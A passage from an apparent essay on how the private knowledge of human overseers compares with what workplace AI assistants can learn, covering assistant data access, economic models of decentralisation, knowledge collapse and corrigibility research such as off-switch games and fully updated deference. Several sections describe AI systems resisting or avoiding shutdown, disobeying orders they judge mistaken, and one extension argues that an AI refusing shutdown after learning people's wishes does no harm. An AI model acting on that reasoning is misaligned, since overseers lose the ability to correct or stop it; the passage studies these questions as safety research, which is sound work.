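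Its advice could also give the secret away. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the foundry is about to cut its capacity. She knows that the AI always recommends leaving in such cases, and does so in 10% of other cases for ordinary reasons. When it recommends leaving and gives no reason, the chance of a cut rises to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%.

If the AI has to ignore the closure, its advice will be no better than if it had never heard of the closure. Suppose a purchasing manager's friend at the foundry has told her about the furnace and doesn't mind her acting on it. She then has an advantage over an AI that knows the same thing, because she has permission to use it. That advantage won't shrink as the AI learns more.

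Within one company the AI may have more freedom. If it works for both the finance director and the operations manager, it could properly protect the database for the company's sake, but perhaps not tell the operations manager about the sale. A sudden refusal to delete old customer records might make her wonder why. The company could avoid this by having the AI ask the finance director for sign-off before it deletes any customer data, whether or not it knows of a sale. The operations manager would then learn nothing from the request, because the AI always makes it, and it would go to the person who knows the plan. The warehouse operator, by contrast, could take her robot's question as a warning of a hazard only if the robot didn't ask every time. The drawback of the sign-off rule is that the finance director would have to answer many requests that have nothing to do with any sale.

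## Workplace assistants that read the mail, files and meetings

The operations manager learned about the possible sale in a corridor, where no AI was listening. But most of what people in a company tell each other passes through email, shared files and online meetings, and by 2026 the large AI developers were selling assistants that can search all three. An administrator decides which of these sources the assistant can search, and that choice partly determines how much an overseer knows that the AI does not.

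### What the assistants can reach

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, draws on a software layer called Work IQ, which covers Word and Excel files, Outlook email, Teams meetings and chats, and data about who works with whom and how often (Patton, 2026, *A closer look at Work IQ*). Companies can add other programs through hundreds of ready-made connectors. In one of Patton's sample requests, a user asks how problems that a parts supplier raised in last week's Teams call might affect stock and sales. If the pump company's purchasing manager had made her promise to the foundry in a transcribed Teams call, Copilot could have searched for it.

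Gemini has similar access. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that draws on a user's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, so the user no longer has to explain the background to every request. OpenAI and Anthropic don't run the office software that most companies use, so their assistants connect to other firms' services. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365* connector, for example, lets Claude search Outlook, Teams, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

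Some assistants also keep a memory from one conversation to the next. Copilot stores what users tell it to remember and infers more from their past chats. In August 2026, Anthropic gave its chatbot a memory shared with Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) reports that Claude also began adding topics to its memory during a chat instead of summarising it afterwards. Users can choose whether it remembers sensitive topics.

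A shared memory could give the AI the most private of the manager's four facts, her plan to bring back a discontinued product, which she has told no colleague about. Suppose she tells Claude about the plan when she asks for help drafting a letter to the product's former customers. If she later has Cowork clear out old databases, the agent may already have the information it needs to leave the customer records alone.

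### Permission and search

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that their assistants can retrieve only what the user is already allowed to see. An operations manager's assistant can't open the finance director's mailbox, so it won't notice his meetings with a prospective buyer unless the manager can see his calendar. An agent with its own account may have wider access. Anthropic notes that a custom connector with a shared credential can access whatever that credential can, which could be more than the overseer is allowed to read.

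Under the usual rule, the assistant can read only records that the manager could have read herself. She has forgotten most of them, which gives the assistant an advantage, but she also knows things that were never recorded.

Administrators can narrow the assistant's access further. If they switch off Drive as a source, Gemini stops looking through it for relevant files, but will still consult a file that the user names. Copilot users with the necessary licence have Work IQ on by default and can turn it off with a button, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*

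Access is also of little use unless the assistant finds the right message at the right time. Suppose the manager once confirmed her promise to Mr Lindqvist in an email: "Don't worry, your order history is safe with us until the insurers are done." The agent's request concerns a database that no program has read for fourteen months, and a search for the database's technical name would miss the email. Copilot's index has a better chance of finding it because it searches by meaning as well as by keyword. It passes on a limited set of likely matches, and Patton doesn't report how often they include a message like this one.

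Anthropic says that Claude looks at a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive only when a request requires it, and then retrieves as little as it needs. This is good for privacy, but an agent that searches only for what a task seems to require must already suspect that somebody has made a promise in order to find it. It can fail like the overseer who would have remembered Mr Lindqvist if anyone had mentioned him. An agent could instead process messages as they come in. OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, so an agent could add each new promise to a list months before anyone proposes a deletion.

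### Recording, inferring and asking

An assistant can read only the facts that somebody has written down, but developers are expanding what gets written down. ChatGPT's record feature, which OpenAI introduced in June 2025, turns the audio of a meeting or voice note into text that ChatGPT can search later, according to ITPro's *Latest ChatGPT update lets users record meetings*. Google Meet can take notes automatically, and Google has announced that these notes will include pictures of the slides and charts people present. Someone still has to turn the recording on, and people who know that an assistant will search the transcript may keep delicate remarks for unrecorded conversations. The recording would then capture routine facts and miss the most important ones.

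An AI can also infer facts that nobody stated. Patton writes that Work IQ helps Copilot learn which projects are important, how often people collaborate and how quickly they communicate. In March 2026, Microsoft was also planning to build Copilot's memory from people's activity in Teams, Outlook, Word and other programs. If the finance director suddenly shares a folder of five-year accounts with an outside law firm, an assistant with access to that activity could judge that a sale of the company had become more likely, even if nothing it had read mentioned one.

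By combining many records, an assistant can even infer things that no employee knew. *Context Engineering*, an essay by cpwalker, who works in legal AI, describes a system that analysed hundreds of sales calls. It found that prospective customers of one type kept describing the same unmet need in almost the same words. Nobody had noticed because each salesperson had heard only a few of the calls.

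Asking seems to be the least developed way for these assistants to learn what a manager knows. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks setup questions when a user builds a workplace agent. But those questions come long before the decision they might affect, when the manager has no reason to think of Mr Lindqvist. She could tell Copilot, unprompted, to remember that it must keep his records, though Microsoft's own example of a saved memory is a writing preference, a user's dislike of the passive voice.

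The table shows how well each route reaches the manager's four facts.

| The manager's fact | Reading records | Recording more | Inferring from traces | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her feel for which "dead" systems people still use | Old support requests may show some of it | Helps little, since she rarely talks about it | The best route, from her past approvals and refusals | She can say yes or no, but may not be able to say why |
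| Her promise to Mr Lindqvist | Works only if someone mentioned it in writing | Works if someone recorded the call | Weak, since one promise leaves few traces | Works if the question mentions customers |
| Her plan for the old product | Works once she writes notes or a draft | Works only if she talks about it | Works once she starts preparing | The easiest route, once she has decided |
| The finance director's hope of selling | His mail may show it, but her assistant can't read it | Works only if he allows it | Works if the AI can see his meetings and files | He can answer, but she may have to keep his secret |

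Each fact has at least one route by which an AI could learn it, and none has a route that works every time.

### The same model with less context

One could measure what an assistant gains from its access by running the same model on the same decisions with and without the company's records. OpenAI came fairly close to this in a small part of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, each of which typically takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts then compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

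Normally, the prompt gives the model all the context it needs. In an extra experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing guidance on where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders judged GPT-5's work from the shorter prompts to be worse than its work from the full ones, and the researchers report that the model struggled to work out the missing context.

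This experiment measured something different from an overseer's private information. If a prompt no longer mentions which spreadsheet contains the sales figures, a more capable model could still find them by searching the attached files. But that search would not turn up a promise that someone made by telephone. GPT-5's lower score therefore reflects its skill at finding information in the files as well as its need for facts.

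A longer prompt can also help without supplying missing facts. In another experiment in the same study, Patwardhan and colleagues added general instructions, such as to check the layout of every page before submitting it. The instructions contained no facts about any particular task, but they raised GPT-5's win rate in comparisons by 5 percentage points. A company that finds its assistant works better with access to old files would have to check whether the files supplied missing facts or just good examples of how to write a report.

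The digital twin studies also varied how much information models had about the same people, but the models predicted survey answers, and GDPval graded finished documents. A test for sign-offs would need real proposals, such as a hundred deletions that a manager had approved or refused, and her reasons. Researchers could then count how many of her justified refusals the AI predicted with access to her mail, and how many without it.

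### Why rising scores don't measure this

Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly on the GDPval benchmark, and that experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of tasks. But the study excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal information about identifiable people or communication between individuals, and nearly everything the operations manager knows about the database falls under one of those exclusions. A model could score 100% on GDPval without having information about any company, so the scores are a poor measure of how quickly the AI is catching up with its overseer.

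METR's measure of task length has the same limitation, because the length of a task depends on who does it. One crash took METR's maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81 minutes. An AI that fixes the same crash has completed either a 5-minute or an 81-minute task, depending on whose time is used, and neither number measures how much the AI has learned about METR.

Suppose the pump company replaces its AI model with a better one on Monday. The new model scores higher on every benchmark, but it has no more information about the foundry than the old one had, and it has less if the old model's memory doesn't carry over. On Tuesday, an administrator gives the new model access to five years of purchasing emails. This sharply increases its situational knowledge without changing its benchmark scores.

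The two are not completely independent, because a better model can infer more from the same emails. It might notice that the foundry always delivers to the pump company first and suspect there is a reason. Better benchmark scores are therefore some evidence that an AI will make better use of the traces it can see, but no evidence about how many it can see.

### Slow across the economy, sudden within a company

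Few companies had given an AI access to their mail, files and meetings by mid-2026, if only because most did not use AI at all. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would reach 50% in early 2031.

The figure gives only a rough idea of access. A firm counts as a user if its staff use a chatbot to polish advertisements, even if the chatbot can't read their mail. A small workshop also counts as much as a company with a hundred thousand employees, so the share of workers at firms that use AI could be quite different.

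Adoption also matters less for these overseers than it might seem, because a company that doesn't use AI has no agent waiting for anyone's approval. In a company that does, the assistant's access can change within a day. It may have no information about the company in the morning, but once an administrator connects the mail system, it can search everything that employees have written and kept there over the years. After that, its knowledge grows only as fast as people produce new records. An overseer who still relies on a judgment from the assistant's first week could badly underestimate what it knows in the second.

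### Who should decide once local knowledge can travel

If AI can copy what a local manager knows, the case for letting that manager decide weakens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine this in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a reply to Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the managers of two of its cafés.

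The three parties first settle who owns each café. Each then decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the amount they add to the business, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined.

A manager will make more effort if she receives more of what it produces. A little extra effort is worth v when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. The same effort would be worth αv if she worked alone, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures her local autonomy. It would be worth λv if headquarters controlled both cafés and could coordinate them, where λ is at least 1.

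With three parties, there are six possible orders of joining. In three of them, the manager joins before headquarters, so she has to work alone, which she can do only if she owns her café. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the remaining two she joins last, and her effort is then worth the same whoever owns the cafés. Leaving those two out, her reward for a little extra effort is

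- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her café,
- λv/6 if headquarters owns both.

Headquarters' ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more overall whenever this condition holds. If a manager could realise 20% of the value of her effort on her own, coordination would have to raise that value by more than 60%. Central ownership can also produce more below this threshold if headquarters' own efforts matter enough.

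Now suppose that a café is worthless to anyone who doesn't know its neighbourhood, and that only its manager can hold this knowledge. When headquarters works with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, because the person who knows how to run it is absent. Without the coordination gain, λv/6 falls to v/6. Taking the café away from the manager weakens her incentive without helping headquarters, so she should own it. Once AI has codified what she knows, headquarters can hold both the knowledge and the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

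Headquarters must also be able to process what it has collected. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K at a time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of only five cafés, but by only about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten. AI therefore favours the centre both by making local knowledge portable and by letting one decision-maker take in more.

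Firms began moving in this direction long before language models. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Those decisions depended on sales records that computers could already read. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that rare situations, unusual preferences and what people pick up from a face or a voice are harder to codify. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI systems collect more data and learn more from a few examples. This is plausible for reading faces but less so for the promise to Mr Lindqvist, because data about a million other promises would not reveal what the manager said to him.

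The model also treats codification as all or nothing, so either only the manager can hold the knowledge or headquarters has all of it at no cost. cpwalker objects that people have to select the right records and keep them current, and that copying everything can be worse than copying too little. In the essay's example, a young company spends its first three years accepting risky contract terms because it needs the business. An AI that learns from the complete file will treat those terms as the company's normal position. A lawyer who was there knows they were a temporary measure, which the contracts may not record. cpwalker concedes that the argument would fail if expert training could build such fast-changing judgement into models.

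Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that people at headquarters also have tacit knowledge. In many franchises, a manual already covers the local decisions, while people at the centre have the skills in marketing and managing supplies. If AI codified those skills, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can make local businesses more independent in this way, but think the benefits of coordination will usually favour the centre when those businesses depend heavily on one another.

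The model is about ownership and effort rather than single approvals, but the dispute is relevant to who should give them. If the AI doesn't know about the promise to Mr Lindqvist, the overseer should be the operations manager who made it. If it doesn't know about the plan to sell the division, the finance director has the tacit knowledge, and a local manager's approval would add little. An AI that has read the company's procedures but nobody's private plans could have good reason to ask central management about some deletions and local managers about others.

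### People who stop finding out

The overseer's knowledge advantage can shrink because the AI learns more or because the overseer learns less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own context, such as one patient's symptoms. Learning about their context takes effort, and an AI that gives good advice about the same context makes that effort less worthwhile, so they put in less.

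In the model, the precision of what a person knows about her context (one divided by the variance, as before) is a sum of three parts:

Y = Y₀ + e + τ.

Here Y₀ is what she knows to begin with, e is what she learns by her own effort, and τ is what the AI's advice adds. Her effort is generally multiplied by a constant, which is set to 1 here. Her judgement is close enough to be useful with probability 2Φ(√Y) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability rises more slowly as Y increases, so the same effort raises it less when τ is large.

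The table applies the model to made-up numbers. It assumes that Y₀ is 1, that a useful judgement is worth 1, that effort costs e²/2 and that general knowledge is plentiful.

| Precision of the AI's advice (τ) | Her effort (e) | Useful judgements | Gain from her own learning | The gain if she had kept her effort at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 73% | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 0.10 | 85% | 1.0 point | 1.9 points |
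| 3 | 0.03 | 96% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

Her judgements get better from row to row, so she isn't making a mistake by learning less. But with advice of precision 1, her contribution falls from 4.4 to 1.0 points. It would have fallen to 1.9 even if she had worked as hard as before, because the AI already supplies much of what she would have found out. The rest of the fall happens because she stops looking. An overseer like this would lose most of her advantage over the AI without noticing any harm.

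In this model, the precision of the AI's advice doesn't depend on how much effort people make. But in a company, much of what an assistant can read exists because someone made an effort. If the purchasing manager stops visiting foundries because the AI compares their offers for her, she will also stop writing emails about what she saw there. The AI's knowledge of the foundries would then go out of date along with hers.

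Acemoglu and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different loss, that of general knowledge. People who study their own problems also add a little to general knowledge, as a programmer does by fixing a bug and posting the solution online. Nobody is paid for this contribution, so it shrinks as people make less effort, and in the worst case general knowledge disappears. This collapse is possible only if effort responds very strongly to incentives. Near the point of collapse, a 1% fall in the reward for learning has to reduce effort by more than 4%. In the table's example, the same fall would reduce effort by about 1%, so general knowledge would shrink but not disappear.

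How strongly real people respond is unknown. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the whole result depends on the strength of this response and that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it. They discuss a study that found about a quarter fewer questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Programmers may have stopped reasoning about their problems, or they may have moved the same reasoning into private chats. In the second case, the AI is gaining context from what they tell it about their situation, even if the public isn't.

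People may also use the time they save to learn something else. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a central test of the model, because the mechanism would fail if people systematically put the freed effort into work that adds to shared knowledge. How overseers use the time also affects how much private information they have. A purchasing manager who no longer has to compare price lists could spend her afternoons on the phone with suppliers and learn more that the AI doesn't know.

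Professional rules can also keep people learning. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives mandatory training as an example of something that could keep some shared knowledge alive even as AI erodes it. Colleagues can also teach one another, which the paper's model largely leaves out. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap, and argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change its results about collapse. In a company, a newcomer may learn about the accounts staff's year-end habits from someone who has worked beside them for twenty years, even if an AI has left her little reason to find out for herself.

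### No measured rate

There does not seem to be any study that gives an overall rate at which AI systems are closing the gap with their overseers. Such a study would need at least two numbers. One is n, the number of relevant facts that an overseer learns each month and the AI lacks. The other is h, the share of her existing private facts that stop being an advantage each month, because the AI learns them or because they cease to matter. If both stay constant, her stock of private facts settles at

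n / h.

Suppose the operations manager picks up 20 such facts a month, and 15% of those she holds go out of date each month. Without an assistant that reads the company's records, she has about 133 private facts at any time. If the company connects one, the assistant learns a further 25% of them each month, which raises the monthly loss rate, h, to 40%. Her stock falls to 100 after one month and 68 after three, and eventually levels off at 50 because new promises and plans keep arriving.

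If she also comes to rely on the assistant and picks up only 10 new facts a month, the stock eventually falls to 25. Halving n reduces her advantage as much as doubling h does. But if h rises because the AI learns her facts faster, the AI can use them, whereas if n falls because she has stopped finding things out, neither she nor the AI has the other ten facts each month.

A company could roughly estimate h from its own sign-offs. Each time an overseer refused a proposal, the system could prompt the overseer to record which fact decided it. Someone could then check whether that fact was in the records the AI could search at the time and, if not, when it first appeared there. After a few months, the company would know how often its overseers relied on facts outside the records and how long those facts stayed outside. This log of refusals would omit every case in which the overseer forgot the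 fact and approved the proposal.

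## An AI that has learned everything it can observe about its overseer

If an AI learned everything its overseer knows, her observations would be redundant and it would no longer need to wait for her, as Garber and colleagues showed for their games. In practice, it is hard to tell whether an AI has learned all this or only appears to have.

### The problem of fully updated deference

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley, hopes to make AI systems defer to people by keeping the systems uncertain about what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that such an AI would do better to find out what people want than to wait for their decisions, and that it would then have no reason to defer. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

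*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the dispute using the example of an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off, so it drops the blue theory and considers the other two equally likely. Suppose the right product is worth 100, the wrong one is worth nothing, and people would achieve 70 without the AI's help.

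| What the AI does next | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets the programmers switch it off | 70 |
| Stays on, finds out which theory is right, then acts on it | Nearly 100 |

CHAI's argument compares the first three rows. Of these, letting the programmers switch the AI off is best whenever people would achieve more than 50 by themselves. If the AI had a million theories instead of two, its own best guess would be worth far less, and even clumsy humans would do better than that guess. MIRI's objection adds the last row.

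That would help if one of the theories were true. But if people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI will collect evidence until it is sure which of its wrong theories fits best, and then act on that one. It might also resist the programmers long before it finishes learning. In an exchange reproduced in the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a capable AI can foresee having the evidence later, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown now.

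An AI may be willing to learn from people but not to defer to them, even when being switched off is not at issue. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Like the confident robot in the off-switch game, it does better to act at once than to defer to her answer if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. Hearing her answer can't make the assistant worse off, because it can still book the hotel if she says no. But if 2% of her answers were misleading, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

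### Can the AI be wrong for good?

Russell replies that the paperclip example depends on somebody having given the AI a bad list of theories. An AI that starts by giving some probability to every goal people might have should move towards the right one as evidence comes in, and it should act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. He argues that even if its starting beliefs ruled out people's exact goal but included one that differed by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had.

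One can extend this reply to say that if the AI has correctly learned what people want and calculates that a shutdown would leave them worse off, it is right, and its refusal to shut down does them no harm. Similarly, if an agent has learned of the promise to Mr Lindqvist, it will keep his records without asking the manager, and nobody loses anything.

Yudkowsky answers that nobody yet knows how to write down starting beliefs that would lead an AI to the right goal. He expects that any rule people can state now would lead the AI to something far from human values. According to the essay, the two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct.

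Designers who rely on an AI's uncertainty therefore still have to do the hardest part of the work, which is to find a way for the AI to learn that eventually gives the right answer. If they find one, they won't need the AI to defer once it has finished learning, but otherwise it will stop deferring just when they need it to. Deference may still be useful for a long time before then, since an AI that is far from having all the evidence has much to gain by asking. How long depends partly on whether people's understanding of their own judgement and its errors improves as fast as the AI does.

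### A sign error

An AI with an ordinary goal can still be certain and mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can cause this in a game similar to the off-switch game. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

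In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and always takes it. If it is ordered to take the safe action, it treats the order as a mistake, because it calculates that the risky action is best whatever θ is. Even if the AI learned that θ is 1, it would value the risky action at 54, when it is really worth −50.

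In 5% of all cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which loses the human 2.5 on average. That is more than she can ever gain, so she would be better off without the AI. An off switch changes nothing if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-wire the AI to obey the switch, she can order the safe action and switch the AI off if it does something else. She then gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But Carey shows that a faulty AI may then have an incentive to avoid situations in which she could press the switch.

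The human in this game knows a relevant fact, θ, but telling the AI is useless if the AI is faulty. The faulty AI doesn't know that its own program contains an error, and it has no way to take this into account. An argument for sign-off based on the AI's uncertainty fails in this case, because the AI isn't uncertain about the thing it has got wrong.

Some researchers therefore look for designs that don't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make an AI accept changes even if, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it isn't trying to serve the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an AI that is neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time. Such an AI wouldn't need to be uncertain about its objective to be willing to shut down.

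### Obedience falls as the robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how an AI's behaviour changes as it approaches the point where it has learned everything it can observe about its overseer. In the paper's model, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Each possible action has several features, and its value is the sum of those features multiplied by weights that only the human knows. She sometimes gives a bad order, but she is less likely to make a serious mistake than a minor one. The robot estimates the weights from her orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

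If a robot has a correct model of its overseer and makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better if she makes mistakes. As its estimate of the weights approaches the truth, it comes to follow her orders only when they are right. The robot eventually gains most from independence when she makes mistakes often, but it also learns more slowly from her then, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

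These results change if the robot's model leaves out a feature that the overseer cares about. The robot then obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to, but still eventually gains the full benefit of acting independently. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

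Suppose the agent that maintains the company's databases judges deletions only by storage cost and privacy risk. When the manager refuses to delete Mr Lindqvist's records because of a promise to him, the agent's model cannot represent her reason. After five hundred approvals that fit the model perfectly, the agent has good statistical grounds for treating her refusal as a mistake. If the model had included promises to customers, even with a weight near zero, the agent could have learned from the refusal.

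Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks after each one whether it would have chosen to obey if that order had been the first it received. A robot that picks the weights under which the order is most probable should nearly always find that it would have obeyed, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of weights. If it often finds that it would have disobeyed, a feature is probably missing, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the test helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

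However, the trial can reveal only features that matter while it runs. If promises affect one order in fifty, there is an 82% chance that none of the first ten orders involves a promise (0.98¹⁰). Carey warns more generally that a system protected against some errors in its model is still vulnerable to the others.

### Asking a mentor less and less

An AI can also allow for what it doesn't know by assuming the worst. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this and decides at each step whether to ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose its action.

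1. It takes its most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, with likelier models more likely to come up, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. It asks if the mentor's result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

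Results range from 0 to 1. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 and the mentor's result is 0.9, an agent whose worst case is 0.5 has a 20% chance of asking. If its worst case is 0.85, the chance falls to 2.5%. A lower worst case makes the agent more likely to ask, but unless the worst case is zero, the agent asks only if the mentor might do better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking approaches zero. Both results hold only in the limit, so they give no bound on how long either takes. The proofs also assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, and only that assumption answers Yudkowsky's objection. The agent also needs far too much computation to run except with very simple models.

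Another theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. For any event within certain limits of complexity, the agent also considers a world that is just like the real one, except that the event would reduce all later rewards to zero. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds, so a pessimistic enough agent avoids the event or asks the mentor.

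The theorem only covers events that one can identify from the agent's own history and its next action. These include deleting a database that a customer has asked about, if the customer's letter is in the history, but not breaking a promise that the manager made by telephone. No agent has yet broken Mr Lindqvist's promise, but the theorem doesn't protect it, because the deletion that would break it looks to the agent like hundreds of earlier ones that did no harm.

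The mentor in the model has no private facts either, since the mentor's choices depend on the same history that the agent has. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads always gives twice the reward. The agent rightly learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does. If a manager refuses one deletion in fifty for private reasons, her refusals could look similarly random to the agent, because nothing in the history would explain them. Her refusals would be worth copying, but the agent wouldn't know when to refuse.

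Other work examines when an agent can safely stop asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error. It can safely ask less and less often only if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, extends the result for learnable mentors to an agent that must also earn high rewards. The agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has seen, and otherwise applies what it learned in similar ones. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

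That guarantee can be very slow to take effect. If situations differ in n ways, the limit on the agent's total shortfall after T steps grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the guaranteed average shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10.

A rule to ask in unfamiliar situations depends on the agent being able to see what makes them different. If a database is covered by a spoken promise that isn't in the agent's data, it looks the same as one that isn't covered, so the agent would apply what it learned from other databases and not ask.

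### What watching leaves open

An AI that has watched everything its overseer does may still not know why she does it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, seeing her take such an action cannot make the AI certain that she has the first goal.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 2% chance that the manager plans to bring back the discontinued product. If she does, she has to keep the old customer database. If she doesn't, she has no reason to prefer keeping it to deleting it, and is equally likely to do either. The AI sees her keep it. The probability of a plan rises to

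0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 3.9%.

This is still below the 4.8% at which keeping the database becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, so the AI would recommend deleting it. She could settle the matter by answering one question. Watching her for longer would help if she made a fresh choice each month, but it would add nothing if she hadn't thought about the database.

So an AI can learn everything it can observe about its overseer without making her knowledge redundant. Her knowledge would be redundant only if each fact she has would change what she does, somewhere the AI can see it, before the decision.

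### How fast a fact loses its value

In the file deletion game, one can calculate how much the human's fact is still worth as the AI gets better at guessing it. Suppose the AI has found a clue to the operating system version and guesses correctly with probability q, whichever version it is. If the human tells the AI the version, it earns 2 on average, as before. Otherwise, it has to rely on its guess.

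When q is 90%, the AI runs modern code if it guesses version 2.0. This earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 and happens half the time, so modern code earns 2 on average. The AI runs legacy code if it guesses version 1.0, which earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6, or 1.3 on average. The two types of code are equally common, so the AI earns 1.65 on average without being told the version, and being told adds 0.35. When q is at least 75%, being told adds 3.5 × (1 − q), which is proportional to the AI's error rate.

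The result is very different if a crash is a disaster. In the last column of the table, the payoff for running modern code on version 1.0 is −500 instead of −5, and everything else is the same.

| How often the AI guesses correctly | Value of being told, crash costs 5 | Value of being told, crash costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 0.035 | 1.26 |
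| 99.9% | 0.0035 | 0.13 |

When the AI improves from 50% to 99%, the fact loses nearly 98% of its value in the original game but only 16% in the dangerous one. With the larger loss from a mistake, running modern code is worthwhile only if 5q is more than 500 × (1 − q), which requires a confidence q of more than about 99.01%. An AI that is right 99% of the time falls just short, so it must leave modern code alone, just as it would with no clue. Nearly all of the fact's remaining value of 1.26 comes from modern code that the AI could run safely if it knew the version.

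The human's fact is therefore valuable here because it lets the AI act. A careful AI without the fact wouldn't crash her computer, but it would keep half of the files it could have deleted. High stakes only delay the loss of her advantage, because even a fact about a dangerous action quickly loses its value once the AI's confidence passes the bar, as the last row shows.

### When the human can be wrong too

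These figures assume that the human always reports the right version. If she is right only 95% of the time, her word alone isn't enough to justify running modern code in the dangerous game, which requires 99.0%. An AI that is right 90% of the time can't justify it alone either. But suppose both say "2.0", and their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. The odds that they are right are then

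(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.05) = 171 to 1,

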